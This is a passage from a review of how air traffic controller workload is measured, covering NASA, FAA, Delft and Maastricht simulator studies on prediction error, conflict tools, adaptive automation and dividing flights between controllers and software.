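A traffic manager also needs features that software can forecast. The MITRE study *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics for Realtime Traffic Flow Management* examined how well candidate features could be predicted up to two hours ahead and, separately, how well they matched controllers' ratings of complexity. These two requirements conflict. The distance between two aircraft matters a lot to a controller, but if position errors grow by a quarter of a nautical mile per minute, as they did in 1990s figures, each aircraft could easily be 30 nautical miles from its predicted position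 after two hours.

The FAA supported several years of work on such metrics. Another paper with the same short title, *Dynamic density* (2002), describes them as a better basis for sector limits than the simple aircraft count behind the Monitor Alert Parameter. The count has the advantage that everyone understands it.

Henderson and colleagues describe the Traffic Load Prediction Device used at Britain's en route centres, which forecasts the aircraft count in each sector up to four hours ahead and plots a complexity line over that forecast. The line is a weighted sum of factors such as the number of aircraft entering, climbing or descending, plus a fixed extra amount for flights on routes that experts have marked as troublesome. Engineers calibrated the weights separately for each sector. Supervisors use the forecasts to decide when to split a sector and whom to put on duty. *Graph-based Complexity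 Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* reports that such tools exaggerate complexity when a quiet sector has several aircraft on the marked routes, and that they calculate complexity as if flights stay on their filed routes, which controllers often change.

Every weight in these formulas comes from controllers working with the equipment they had at the time. If a centre installs a conflict probe that halves the effort of each conflict, D stays the same for the same traffic. A measure based only on traffic can therefore show that flow management lowered the task load in a sector, but not that a tool at the controller's position lowered workload.

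### Predicting the rating by machine learning

A more ambitious approach uses software to find the relationship between the traffic and the controller's rating. Pang and colleagues tried this in 2023 with six retired controllers who had worked in approach facilities but never at Phoenix. Each handled three 25-minute scenarios. One had up to 6 aircraft, another had up to 21, and the third added four disruptions to the same heavy traffic, including a pilot who stopped answering the radio and a sudden change of runway.

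The controllers rated their workload on a scale of 1 to 7 at 3, 12 and 21 minutes, for 54 ratings in total. The software needed a label for every five seconds of traffic, so the researchers interpolated the rest, and about 99% of the labels are estimates. The labels do not reflect conflicts that began and ended between two ratings.

The model treats each aircraft as a point in a network, links the points according to distance, and follows how the network changes over three minutes. Its ratings were right about 55 per cent of the time in light traffic, 74 per cent in heavy traffic and 70 per cent with the disruptions. A linear formula using only the aircraft count was right much less often, about 31 per cent of the time. Pang and colleagues also had the model give a range of ratings wide enough to contain the true one 95 per cent of the time. That range typically covered about five of the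 seven levels, which is too wide to tell a supervisor much.

Lemetti and colleagues predicted the rating from eye and head measurements instead of the traffic. They divided their recordings into 667 three-minute slots and described each by 42 features, such as average pupil size. Their best method gives a new slot the label of the recorded slots most like it. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with false alarms and missed cases. The method scored 0.870 at separating high workload from the rest and 0.788 at separating low, medium and high. With only seven features, the score on the simpler task was 0.864.

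Only about 50 of the 667 slots had high ratings, judging by the percentages Lemetti and colleagues give. Slots from the same controller also appeared in both the training data and the test data, so the software may partly have learned how each person's eyes behave when busy. They say the next step is to test it on controllers it has never seen, which would show much better how it would perform in a control room. The software would at least let a centre measure workload without interrupting controllers to ask for ratings, provided they agreed to have a camera on their faces all day.

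Some researchers measure workload without ratings. Lemetti and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Gianazza treated the merging of two sectors as a sign of low workload, no change as medium and a split as high, and predicted these levels correctly about 82 per cent of the time. These labels reflect supervisors' decisions, which also depend on staffing. A busy sector stays whole if no controller is free to take the other half.

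The British forecasts of interacting aircraft pairs, described in the previous section, also use no ratings. Two licensed controllers marked which aircraft mattered to each other in batches of 50 traffic pictures, and the researchers tuned their software to match these judgements. On new pictures the software reached an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for a version that other researchers had tuned for Brussels. The forecasts built on it had a correlation of 0.68 with the later number of pairs, compared with 0.55 for a forecast of traffic volume. The only evidence linking those pairs to effort is the two controllers' judgement.

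### Several measures at once

An experiment at Maastricht shows what researchers can learn by combining measures. Controllers at an upper-airspace centre are normally allowed to work only the sectors they are endorsed for, which makes absences hard to cover. The German Aerospace Center has developed a tool that compares a controller's past experience with the demand expected in a sector and labels the controller "able" or "not able" to work it. *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident* (Hagl, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the tool with 17 controllers. Each worked two simulated runs of about 40 minutes on familiar sectors and three on sectors they were not endorsed for.

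| Average result | Own sectors | Other sectors, "able" | Other sectors, "not able" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I had to strongly engage my mental resources" (1 to 6) | 2.79 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Could have managed for a normal work period (1 to 6) | 5.71 | 4.37 | 4.32 |
| Awareness of the traffic situation (0 to 6) | 5.54 | 4.39 | 4.08 |
| Heart rate variability (logarithm; lower suggests more stress) | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.60 |

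The controllers felt that unfamiliar sectors took more effort and that they understood the traffic there less well. Their heart rate variability barely changed, and no safety event in any run was attributable to them. The ratings alone might lead someone to conclude that the scheme was a bad idea, while the heart data or the safety record alone might lead them to conclude that it had no drawbacks. Hagl and colleagues conclude from all three measures that the work was demanding but within what the controllers could cope with.

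That is plausible, but the heart data support it only weakly. With 17 people, the results are consistent with variability falling by about 15 per cent on the unfamiliar sectors, or not falling at all. Differences between individuals accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the variation in the heart measure, but less than a quarter of the variation in answers to the question about mental engagement. A run that everyone agreed was stressful would have helped to show whether the chest strap could detect stress in this setting.

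Hagl and colleagues also report that workload stayed within acceptable limits in every condition, meaning that the average was on the favourable side of the scale. Mental engagement averaged 4.06, above the midpoint of 3.5, so that item seems to fail the test unless they regard strong engagement as good. The tool's two labels made no significant difference to any measure, perhaps because its criteria for labelling someone "not able" were too cautious.

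### Why the measures disagree

Automation sometimes only shifts a controller's work from one task to another. A controller with a conflict probe may do less mental arithmetic and report less effort, while an eye tracker shows more time spent on the probe's list and less on the radar display. Both findings would be correct, because reading the list is easier than searching for conflicts but takes time away from watching the traffic.

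Controllers also adjust the job to fit the time they have. With twelve aircraft, a controller might offer pilots shortcuts and find them smoother altitudes. With eighteen, the same controller drops these courtesies and may give the same workload rating. If a new tool frees some time at eighteen aircraft and the controller uses that time to offer shortcuts again, the rating stays the same. Researchers will detect this benefit only if they also count the shortcuts.

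A low workload rating might mean that the tool is helping, or that the controller has stopped looking, because controllers spend no effort on conflicts they haven't noticed. In one of the conflicts that Navia and colleagues scripted, two aircraft were due to come too close after 140 seconds, and 16 of the 24 students failed to prevent it. Those 16 looked at the two aircraft for 16 seconds in total, compared with 36 seconds for the students who solved it, and almost never intervened. Licensed controllers would surely have done better, but the same principle applies to them.

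Timing also causes some disagreement. *Complexity Metric Comparison Study for Controller Workload Prediction* (Toy, 2015) compared ISA ratings from people controlling simulated traffic with dynamic density and with a newer metric based on planned flight paths. The newer metric looked promising only after Toy shifted it in time by 800 to 1,100 seconds, depending on the scenario. Some lag makes sense, since planning for a conflict starts well before the aircraft meet. But picking the best shift for each scenario afterwards will usually improve the match, and a supervisor would need to know the shift beforehand.

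### Which measure for which question

| Question | Suitable measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the work feel easier? | Ratings from the same controllers, with and without the tool, on the same traffic | Ratings bunch at the low end, and controllers may have dropped tasks |
| Where did the controllers' time and attention go? | Eye tracking, radio time, number of instructions | A silent controller may be thinking hard |
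| Did they have attention to spare? | Delay in answering a probe question or accepting a handoff | A delay may only mean that the task could wait |
| Were they under stress? | Heart rate variability against each person's own baseline | People differ far more than conditions do |
| Did flow management thin out the traffic? | Aircraft count or dynamic density, in the sector and its neighbours | Shows task load only |
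| Did the controllers miss anything? | Late or missed conflicts, lost separation | Extra effort can hide the strain |

Researchers need workload ratings as well as traffic counts to learn whether flow management also eased the work. Ratings are harder to get because researchers have to ask working controllers for them on ordinary days, including days when the forecast was wrong.

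## Simulator experiments on how accurate prediction must be

The most direct way to test whether less accurate predictions increase controllers' workload is to give controllers the same tools and traffic several times, add a known amount of error to the predictions each time, and record the workload. NASA did this in January 2013 at its Ames Research Center in California, in a human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real controllers handled simulated traffic.

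Mercer and colleagues tested the idea that controllers make up for bad predictions with extra effort until they reach a workload ceiling, after which performance drops. If this is right, workload ratings should climb well before performance visibly drops. The researchers wanted to know how large the prediction errors had to be before controllers reached that ceiling or rejected the tools.

### Spoiling the forecast

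Twelve retired controllers took part, but only four worked the sectors under test. They formed two pairs, which handled the same traffic at the same time with no contact between the pairs. In each pair, one controller worked a high sector north-west of Atlanta and passed the arrivals down to a partner in the low sector. Two streams of arrivals merged in the low sector and had to cross a single point, two minutes apart, before entering approach control's airspace. An aircraft that crossed within 25 seconds of its scheduled time counted as on time. The controllers also had to keep the arrivals clear of other flights passing through.

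Beside each arrival, the screen showed the time the flight still had to lose to cross on schedule. Controllers could test how a new speed, altitude or route would change this delay, or ask the software to suggest one. They also had a list of predicted conflicts. All these tools used the same trajectory predictions, so any prediction error affected all of them.

The researchers added errors of 10, 20, 30 or 40 knots to the wind forecast. They considered 10 knots realistic, and field trials had recorded errors as large as 40. They also made aircraft climb and descend differently from the software's assumptions. For example, if the software expected a flight to need 100 nautical miles for its descent, the flight might need 90 or 110. In the realistic setting, about two-thirds of aircraft were within 5 per cent of the assumed distance. In the large-error setting, about two-thirds were within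 12.5 per cent, and a few were off by more than 30 per cent.

Each run lasted 55 minutes. Twelve main runs covered six combinations of error, each with two sets of traffic, one of which had much longer delays. Another eleven runs tested larger errors, harder traffic and different tools.

### Workload hardly moved

In the main runs the controllers delivered 578 of 598 aircraft on time, or 97 per cent, and the rate was at least 94 per cent for every combination of errors. They rated their workload from 1 to 6 on a keypad every three minutes. The average rating for each combination was between 2.2 and 2.37, and the differences were not statistically significant. Traffic affected workload more, with an average rating of 2.5 for the traffic set with long delays and 2.1 for the other. Increasing the wind error from 30 to 40 knots raised the average rating only from 2.4 to 2.5, and every aircraft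 arrived on time.

Mercer and colleagues had predicted a different pattern. Controllers did not reach a ceiling, perhaps only because the errors were too small or the traffic too light. But the ratings did not rise toward one either, which counts against the part of the hypothesis in which compensating takes noticeable effort.

One reason is that even large errors changed the controllers' task only a little. In *Influences of Uncertainties and Traffic Scenario Difficulties in a Human-In-The-Loop Simulation*, Bienert, Mercer and colleagues replayed the traffic with nobody controlling it and measured the average delay shown on the screen as aircraft entered the high sector. Large errors changed this delay from 68 seconds to 47 in the easier traffic, and from 3 minutes 26 seconds to 3 minutes 35 in the harder traffic. The difficulty of the traffic mattered far more, because delaying an aircraft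 by three and a half minutes usually takes turns as well as speed changes. Some aircraft had much larger errors than these averages suggest, but the software corrected those as the aircraft came closer, and the controller could then order another small change of speed.

An attempt to make the job harder also failed. In one run the researchers scheduled most arrivals 90 seconds apart instead of 120, to leave less room for error. But they kept the traffic the same, so each aircraft needed less delay, and the work may have become easier.

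### Practice may have hidden some of the effect

The researchers originally planned to increase the errors over the first twelve runs and then reduce them again. They dropped the second half when the larger errors did no visible harm, and used the time for other tests. As a result, the largest errors came near the end, when the controllers had the most practice. None of the controllers had known the airspace beforehand, and they had only two days of training. They also worked the same two sets of traffic repeatedly, sometimes with the call signs shuffled.

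In *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently*, Kraut, Mercer and colleagues report how far workload ratings in each run fell below those in the busiest run, so approximate averages can be calculated. The table covers only the two high-sector controllers, who rated their workload higher than their partners did.

| Runs, in order | Wind error | Climb and descent error | Average rating, long delays | Average rating, short delays |
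|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None | None | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 10 knots | 5% | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 and 6 | 30 knots | 5% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 7 and 8 | 10 knots | 12.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 9 and 10 | 20 knots | 5% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 11 and 12 | 30 knots | 12.5% | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 15 and 17 | 40 knots | 12.5% | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The ratings fall gradually until about the eighth or ninth run, then rise as both kinds of error become large. Practice may have made the work easier at first while the errors made it harder later, in which case the flat averages understate how much bad predictions add to workload. Most of the changes could be chance, since the differences have a standard error of about 0.17. The rise from 2.5 to 3.1 in the easier traffic is less likely to be chance. Even so, the ratings for the two sets of traffic differ by 0.4 to 0.7 in every row, about as much as the largest change that prediction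 error could explain.

### The separation losses

The safety results were less reassuring, because controllers let aircraft get too close five times in the 23 runs. All five cases happened in the seven runs that combined a 30-knot wind error with large climb and descent errors. In one case, the two aircraft came within 3.6 nautical miles and 594 feet of each other. One of the four controllers also judged a run with this combination of errors unsafe and unmanageable.

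Mercer and colleagues suggest that correcting for the faulty tools took so much of the controllers' attention that they overlooked or misjudged a nearby aircraft. Three of the five cases fit this explanation well, because they involved an arrival and a flight that was only passing through. Another possible cause is the conflict list, which relied on the same bad predictions and may have given poor warning. Under both explanations, bad predictions did harm that the workload ratings did not capture.

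These five events are limited evidence, however. Two of them involved the same controller and the same pair of aircraft, under different call signs, because the researchers had replayed the traffic. Four of the seven runs used the hardest traffic of the week, and two of the five events came from a single run in which the controllers had lost most of their new tools. The two runs with a 40-knot wind error had no losses of separation. Bienert and colleagues conclude that prediction errors affected safety while workload depended on the traffic, but in the runs they analysed, only one event supports the conclusion about safety.

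### How the controllers coped

Morey, Prevôt and colleagues, in *Controller Strategies for Automation Tool Use*, reviewed recordings from the two high sectors to see how controllers compensated for the errors. The software targeted zero delay for every aircraft. The controllers learned the direction of its error and aimed for a different delay, perhaps 30 to 50 seconds remaining on one route and a few seconds below zero on the other, because the wind affected the two routes differently. The low-sector controller would tell the high-sector partner what margin to leave. One controller reported needing to watch only two aircraft cross the point to work out the error, and another comment was that "once you understood the errors, you adapted and it was fine".

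The experiment made this learning fairly easy. The researchers told controllers at the start of each run what kind and size of error to expect, and they kept the wind error constant throughout the 55 minutes. Real forecast errors vary with altitude and can change when a front arrives during a shift. Mercer and colleagues accepted that errors which changed more often would probably have disrupted the learning. They hoped further data would confirm that automation "does not have to be perfect, just predictable".

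That can't be the whole explanation, because the climb and descent errors varied from one aircraft to the next and controllers could not have learned them in the same way. When those errors were large and the wind forecast was nearly right, the ratings were among the lowest of the week. Arrival spacing is a forgiving task, because a controller who sees a delay change from 20 seconds to 50 can slow the aircraft a little more. A controller has much less room for a second try when a conflict appears late, so the results for spacing are weak evidence of how much error controllers would tolerate in a conflict probe.

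### The prediction error that mattered

The clearest benefit from better prediction appeared in the last six runs, when the researchers took away the new tools, leaving controllers with something close to the equipment of the time, and then gave back some or all of them.

With the basic equipment, controllers delivered 87 per cent of aircraft on time and rated their workload 3.3 on average. With the full set of tools, the on-time rate was at least 94 per cent and the average rating was 2.6 or 2.7. Adding one feature to the basic equipment gave nearly the same result. When a controller typed in a new speed for an aircraft, the software immediately recalculated its arrival time and delay. The older approach was to wait until radar showed the aircraft slowing down, so the displayed delay did not at first reflect the new instruction. Sending instructions to the cockpit electronically brought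 no clear further gain.

This feature improves prediction by removing the error that arises when the software does not know what the controller has told the pilot, rather than errors about the wind or the aircraft. Its effect on workload, about 0.6 points, was several times larger than that of any wind error in the main runs. The researchers could test each set of tools in only two runs, and they warn that other things varied at the same time. However, practice is unlikely to explain the poor result with basic equipment, because controllers had done better with the full tools earlier in the week.

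### Two controllers with the same traffic

The two high-sector controllers, whom Kraut and colleagues call Alpha and Zulu, used the tools quite differently. Alpha usually drew a new route on the screen, checked its effect on the delay and read the route to the pilot. Zulu brought aircraft down early, which slows them over the ground, and often turned them off course and later back again.

Across 14 runs, Morey and colleagues counted 1,055 instructions from Alpha and 1,386 from Zulu, or about 30 per cent more. Alpha's pair also had slightly more aircraft on time, at 98 per cent against 93. But Alpha made more entries on the workstation, about 431 per run compared with 341. The tools seem to have replaced some talking with typing and clicking, and whether that helps depends on which of the two the controller has less time for. Alpha rated the work lighter, at 2.7 on average against Zulu's 3.5,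 although the two may have used the scale differently.

Kraut and colleagues then looked at the busiest run, which had the hardest traffic and only realistic prediction errors. The per-run averages in the table include this run.

| Measure | Alpha, average run | Alpha, busiest run | Zulu, average run | Zulu, busiest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload during the run (1 to 6) | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
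| Level of work, rated afterwards (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 7 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Time pressure (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 2.1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Times an aircraft left its route on a heading | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Extra distance flown per arrival (nautical miles) | 11.2 | 16.9 | 9.0 | 11.8 |

Zulu found the busy run a little harder than usual but less frustrating. Alpha rated the work at the top of the scale. The questionnaire asked about the busiest part of the run, which may explain why its scores rose more than the ratings given during the run. Alpha also switched to giving headings, because telling a pilot to turn takes a few seconds and building a route on the screen takes longer. So Alpha, who relied more on the tools than Zulu did, got less out of them when help would have been most useful.

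These results are not enough to conclude that the tools fail under pressure. Kraut and colleagues suspect that Alpha was trying to help the researchers by using the new equipment, and a week with it is far less practice than a career of giving headings. They also compared only two people, who may have differed in many ways. They recommend having the software offer ready-made solutions when the controller is busy, and training controllers to switch methods as the traffic changes.

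Headings can also make predictions less accurate. Zulu often typed a planned route into the computer but gave the pilot a heading, so the software predicted a slightly different path from the one the aircraft flew. Mercer and colleagues point out that this could undo some of the benefit of conflict detection. Both controllers gave more headings in the busiest run, so predictions may get worse as the sector fills up, however good the weather forecast is.

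Hunt (2013) studied the same simulation in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* and found that controllers' trust in the automation, measured by questionnaire, was distinct from how they relied on it.

### Showing the uncertainty

The NASA controllers had to remember their corrections and apply them mentally. Morey and colleagues propose letting controllers enter a target for each route, such as 30 seconds of delay on the north-western one. The software would then aim for that target, and the controller could use its suggestions directly. This would help when the controller has noticed a steady error, but not when errors differ from flight to flight.

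Another approach is to show how uncertain each forecast is. When arrival predictions reach too far ahead, the people who plan an airport's landing order lose confidence in the software and can't use it effectively. In *Arrival Management Decisions*, Tielrooij, Borst and colleagues (2013) tested a display for these planners based on the probability of each possible arrival time instead of a single predicted minute.

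A made-up example shows why this might help. Suppose the software predicts that two flights will arrive two minutes apart. If each prediction typically errs by one minute, there is about an 8 per cent chance that the flights will arrive in the opposite order. If the typical error is three minutes, the chance is about 32 per cent. The predicted times are the same in both cases. A planner who could also see the typical error might fix the order now in the first case and leave it open in the second, to avoid having to rearrange the sequence later.

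Tielrooij, in *Arrival Management Support in the Presence of Prediction Uncertainty*, describes proposals to begin planning arrivals more than an hour before landing, when small adjustments to the flight can save fuel. Avoiding needless changes at that range could spare sector controllers some work, because they have to pass each change to the pilot, but the planner has a more complicated display to read.

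*Effects of Wind and Trajectory Uncertainty in a 4D Trajectory Management Interface* describes a related design for the controllers themselves, an interface for managing each flight's path in space and time. The designers added the effects of wind and trajectory uncertainty to an earlier version that had already gone through experimental validation.

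## Simulator experiments on conflict tools and higher automation

NASA's arrival experiment varied the prediction errors. Other researchers have kept the predictions accurate and varied how much the software does, from listing conflicts to solving them or controlling whole flights.

### A conflict probe on the associate's desk

In a study for the FAA, *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) tested a planning tool with the same red and yellow alerts and the same kind of trial planning as the probe in American centres today. None of the sixteen controllers had used such a tool before. They worked in pairs on an invented high-altitude sector and took turns as radar controller and radar associate.

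The pairs had one of three sets of equipment. The simplest was paper flight strips. The second replaced the strips with an electronic list that flagged any flight with a predicted conflict. The third, the full tool, added trial planning and a map of the conflicts. Traffic was either light enough that a supervisor would be about to send the associate away or heavy enough that a supervisor would be about to add a third person. During each run of 33 to 40 minutes, the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes.

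Willems and Heiney's results only partly support the statement in their abstract that more automation raised workload. The average workload rating rose slightly with automation, but the rise could be due to chance. The highest rating in each run was significantly higher with the full tool than with the flagged list, but neither differed significantly from paper. Controllers said afterwards that they had worked harder with the full tool than with paper. No measure showed significantly lower workload with the full tool than with paper.

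The two significant results only just passed the usual statistical test. Because of a scheduling problem, the first ten controllers did not work every combination of traffic, position and equipment, and the researchers filled in the missing scores with the overall average. This shrinks real differences between conditions but also makes the scores look more consistent than they were, so a borderline result could be wrong in either direction. The effect of traffic was far too large for this to matter.

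Eye tracking gave a clearer result. With paper strips, the associates looked mostly at the radar display. With the flagged list, they looked about equally at the radar and the tool's screen, and with the full tool they looked more at its screen. When they looked at the tool, they looked mostly at the list of flights, and they made little use of trial planning.

Willems and Heiney think the tool drew the associate away from helping the radar controller. An associate normally helps watch the radar and moves overlapping aircraft labels apart so they can be read. With the automation, associates moved fewer labels, but the radar controllers did not move more in their place. Any added burden on the radar controllers must therefore have come from cluttered labels or from having less help watching the radar. In heavy traffic the associates went back to their usual role and used the tool less, yet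 workload ratings still tended to be higher with it.

The controllers were also new to the probe. They had 15 years' experience on average and read paper strips automatically, but using the probe took conscious effort. Some of that effort came from its design, because the list showed that a flight had a conflict but not with which aircraft, and the associate had to open another window to find out.

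The tool may have helped controllers plan when they had time. In light traffic with the full tool, controllers spent longer on each call to neighbouring sectors, which Willems and Heiney interpret as solving conflicts before the aircraft arrived. They suggest assigning the associate perhaps half an hour before a busy period to remove conflicts with the tool and then return to helping the radar controller. This could lower peak workload, but it would need an extra person during a quiet period, and they did not test it.

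### Software that solves the conflicts

NASA researchers have gone further and let software choose and carry out the solution. Prevôt and colleagues (2012) expected such automation to let fewer people handle more traffic in larger airspaces, and they asked controllers which tasks they would give up. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij (2025) put similar questions to six controllers at Maastricht. They were willing to share or hand over many routine and long-range planning tasks but wanted to keep immediate ones, such as solving short-term conflicts.

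NASA software took over that work in the experiment reported in *The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control* (Edwards, Martin and colleagues, 2017). Eight retired controllers each ran a sector that feeds arrivals into Phoenix. In the manual condition, the controller found and solved conflicts and kept arrivals on schedule. In the other condition, software found and solved conflicts up to 12 minutes ahead, while the controller kept arrivals on schedule, monitored the software and could step in at any time. Both conditions automated handoffs, frequency changes and routine climb and descent instructions, so even the manual condition involved less work than a real controller's job.

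Each run lasted 90 minutes and had three 20-minute periods of steady traffic, with gradual changes between them. The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6 every three minutes.

| Traffic in each period | Controller solves conflicts | Software solves conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, then light, then heavy | 3.67, 2.87, 3.85 | 3.48, 2.85, 3.98 |
| Light, then heavy, then light | 2.78, 4.06, 3.33 | 2.59, 3.60, 3.01 |

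Averaged over the three periods, the software lowered the rating by 0.03 in the first traffic pattern and 0.32 in the second. Edwards and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. Going from light to heavy traffic raised the rating by 0.6 to 1.3, depending on the period. The attention the software freed also did little to improve punctuality. Controllers delivered about 90 per cent of arrivals within 30 seconds of schedule with or without the software, and the average error was 10.7 seconds with it and 11.9 without it.

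The small saving is less surprising given that the researchers planned only nine conflicts in each run, or one every ten minutes. If each takes 50 seconds, the value Welch and colleagues used in 2007, they would take up about 8 per cent of the controller's time. Unplanned conflicts would add to that, but time spent watching the software would reduce the saving.

The controllers seem to have kept watching for conflicts. Arrivals became less punctual around the times of some planned conflicts, even when the software was responsible for solving them. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the controllers gave up some accuracy in spacing to make sure the conflicts did not happen. If so, the controllers still had much of the checking to do.

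The ratings also depended on the preceding traffic. Without the software, controllers rated the light period after the heavy one 3.33, compared with 2.78 for the light period before it, although the aircraft counts were about the same. With the software, the difference was smaller, 3.01 against 2.59, and could be due to chance. Edwards and colleagues ruled out leftover delays as the cause because the controllers had cleared them during the ten-minute transition. A traffic manager who looks only at a forecast count would treat the two light periods as equal.

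### Support that switches on when needed

Automation that helps most at some moments and gets in the way at others might work better if it were active only part of the time. Adaptive automation changes its own level during the work in response to a trigger. Controllers could instead switch it on themselves, but this adds a task when they are already busy. Willems and Heiney cite a 1994 experiment in which people who had to turn on automation during an unexpected rise in workload made more errors on their other tasks.

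It is difficult to choose what should trigger adaptive automation. Most designs wait until workload has risen, by which time the controller may already be struggling. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, tried to act earlier by detecting poor decisions that would create more work. They cite operational data in which controllers' solutions to about half of short-term conflict alerts set off further alerts.

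Their software counted the pairs of aircraft on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. If an instruction raised the count, the software classed it as a bad decision. After one, two or three bad decisions, depending on the condition, it gave advice for 30 seconds. Each piece of advice was a new heading for an aircraft. If the participant did not accept or reject the heading within 15 seconds, the software sent it automatically, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale. A fourth condition had no advice.

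Eighteen students and staff from Delft's aerospace faculty handled simplified traffic at double speed and could change only headings. With the strictest setting, which intervened after one bad decision, they had fewer conflicts than without advice, and the median number of short-term alerts per run fell from two to zero.

Neither the workload ratings given during the run nor the NASA-TLX scores changed significantly. Participants gave fewer heading instructions under the strictest setting, but their total number of actions, including accepting and rejecting advice, stayed about the same. Frustration made up more of the workload score when the software stepped in sooner. The software predicted the aircraft's paths well but did not predict what participants intended to do with the aircraft. Some participants had planned two or three moves ahead, and advice about the next move interfered with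 their plans, even when the software's solution was better.

Other researchers use physiological measurements to trigger automated support. De Rooij cites a 2016 study by Aricò and colleagues as an example of automation that switches according to mental workload estimated from EEG. He also describes an experiment with professional controllers by Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019), in which software used EEG and eye tracking to review the level of automation every five minutes. Performance and satisfaction improved, but the system had only two levels, so it often gave too much or too little support. The five-minute interval is also longer than the warning a conflict alert usually gives.

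A recent European design, the Controller adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), combines several triggers. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe this EU-funded work by researchers in Toulouse and at NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. CODA rates three things as low, medium or high: the traffic, the controller's routine task load, and the controller's mental state, estimated from signals such as EEG and heart activity. It rates each one as it is now and as it will be shortly, then combines the two:

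$$S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p$$

X_c is the current rating and X_p the predicted one, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the weights w_c and w_p add up to 1. CODA compares the highest of the three scores with two thresholds. Above the first, it offers to take over a task and waits for approval. Above the second, higher one, it takes over the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto. It enters this stronger mode only if its estimate of the controller's state is reliable enough. To avoid switching rapidly between modes, CODA uses separate, lower thresholds for stepping back down and waits a minimum time before any change.

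Suppose traffic is medium now, the forecast is high, the weights are equal and the first threshold is 2.4. The traffic score is 2.5, so CODA offers help. If the forecast were medium, the score would be 2 and CODA would not offer help unless another score were high enough. In cases like this, the forecast alone determines whether the controller gets an offer, and a wrong forecast leads to an unnecessary interruption or late help.

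Because the formula uses the highest score, a reading of strain could trigger an offer of help even in a quiet sector. Veyrié and colleagues, however, describe the mental-state estimate as supporting a change of mode when traffic or task load is also high.

CODA leaves all conflict work to the controller. It handles jobs such as transponder code changes, standard arrival routes and handover preparation, and only when they do not affect separation. Automating these jobs may be a sensible way to save time. In the earlier worked example, saving 3 of the 20 seconds needed per aircraft would free 0.063 of the controller's time, nearly as much as halving the conflict work. But if approving CODA's offers took those same 3 seconds, the controller would gain nothing. Veyrié and colleagues developed the design through workshops with expert controllers, and they present lower workload as an aim rather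 than a result.

### By task or by flight

Each of these tools automates part of the controller's job. A conflict probe, for example, compares every flight in the sector with the others, and the controller does the rest of the job for all of them. De Rooij's thesis examines dividing the work by flight instead, with software handling some flights entirely and the controller the others.

He argues that sharing by task often saves less work than expected, because a controller who has to approve a solution may need to redo most of the analysis behind it. It also tends to cause sudden peaks in workload. If the software that solves every conflict in the sector stops working, the controller gets all the conflicts back at once and may be out of the loop. Between peaks, the controller has less to do and more to monitor, which is boring, and loses skill because they no longer practise the automated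 task on any flight.

Sharing the work by flight should keep those skills in use, since the controller still finds conflicts, solves them and talks to pilots. Workload peaks should be smaller if the software hands back one flight at a time. The Maastricht centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, is developing ARGOS, a system in which the computer would handle simple flights and controllers would keep the complicated ones. This could relieve boredom, but controllers would lose the easy flights that now give them a rest between hard ones.

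De Rooij tried a version of this with the six Maastricht controllers. For 90 minutes, each controller had 15 to 30 aircraft in two combined sectors and decided which flights to give to the software. The software changed the altitudes of its own flights and kept them apart. The controller had to resolve any conflicts between the software's flights and their own.

The controllers handled flights for only 23 per cent of the total flight time but gave 51 per cent of all instructions. In 116 of about 620 cases, a controller took a flight for a minute or less, often to give it a shortcut, which the software could not do, and then handed it over. This may explain why workload ratings did not follow the share of flights the software had. Easy flights need little attention, and controllers often gave the few instructions they did need. De Rooij ran no comparison without the software, so the experiment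 does not show whether the software reduced workload overall.

One controller gave nearly everything to the software for the first hour, then began steering flights by hand. The controller called this a test of the automation, but De Rooij thinks it may have been a sign of boredom. All six controllers paid less attention to the software's flights, although they remained responsible for them. One was surprised by an alert involving one of his own aircraft and an automated one, which he had overlooked in "a sea of blue aircraft" (automated flights were shown in blue).

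Such mixed conflicts are the main weakness of sharing by flight. Giving the software a whole sector would avoid most of them, but most of the controllers rejected this. They preferred to allocate flights according to whether those flights would interact with others. In a later, larger experiment, de Rooij compared this method with a simpler one based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred the method based on interactions, and it was slightly more efficient.

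That method needs good trajectory prediction. If the software wrongly predicts that a climbing aircraft will stay clear of other aircraft, it may take a flight that the controller should have kept. Aircraft can now send the ground the path calculated by their onboard computers, including the preferred point to begin descending. This should reduce such mistakes, but in 2024 only about 130 of Maastricht's 5,500 daily flights sent this data.

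### Where the designs agree and why the results differ

The researchers agree that controllers should be able to overrule the software, but disagree about who should solve conflicts. NASA gave the whole task to the software, CODA's designers leave it entirely to the controller, and Maastricht plans to divide it between the two by flight.

Several of the experiments also suggest that software adds work when it does not fit the controller's plans or methods, a problem that better wind forecasts would not solve. The Delft participants were frustrated by advice that ignored their next moves. The Maastricht controllers had to take flights back to give shortcuts, and the FAA's associates had to open another window to see which aircraft were in conflict. In NASA's arrival experiment, too, the clearest gain came from software that kept up with the controller's instructions.

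| Experiment | Participants | Practice | Who rated workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
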